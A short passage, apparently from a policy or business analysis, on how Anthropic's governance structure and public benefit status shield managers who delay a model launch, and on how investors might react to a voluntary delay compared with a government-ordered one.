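Anthropic's shareholders could not simply vote for a launch. The founders control most of the votes, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance profit against the good of the people it affects. These arrangements protect managers who want to hold back a launch, but they don't oblige anyone to buy more shares. SAN expects tough questions from investors if OpenAI releases a stronger model while Anthropic waits.

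Shareholders would probably be more patient with a lab that chose to wait than with one under state orders, because a lab that chose to wait could still launch when money ran short. If officials held the decision, shareholders would want to know when sales might resume and what the model can do, and the lab might not be allowed to disclose either one.
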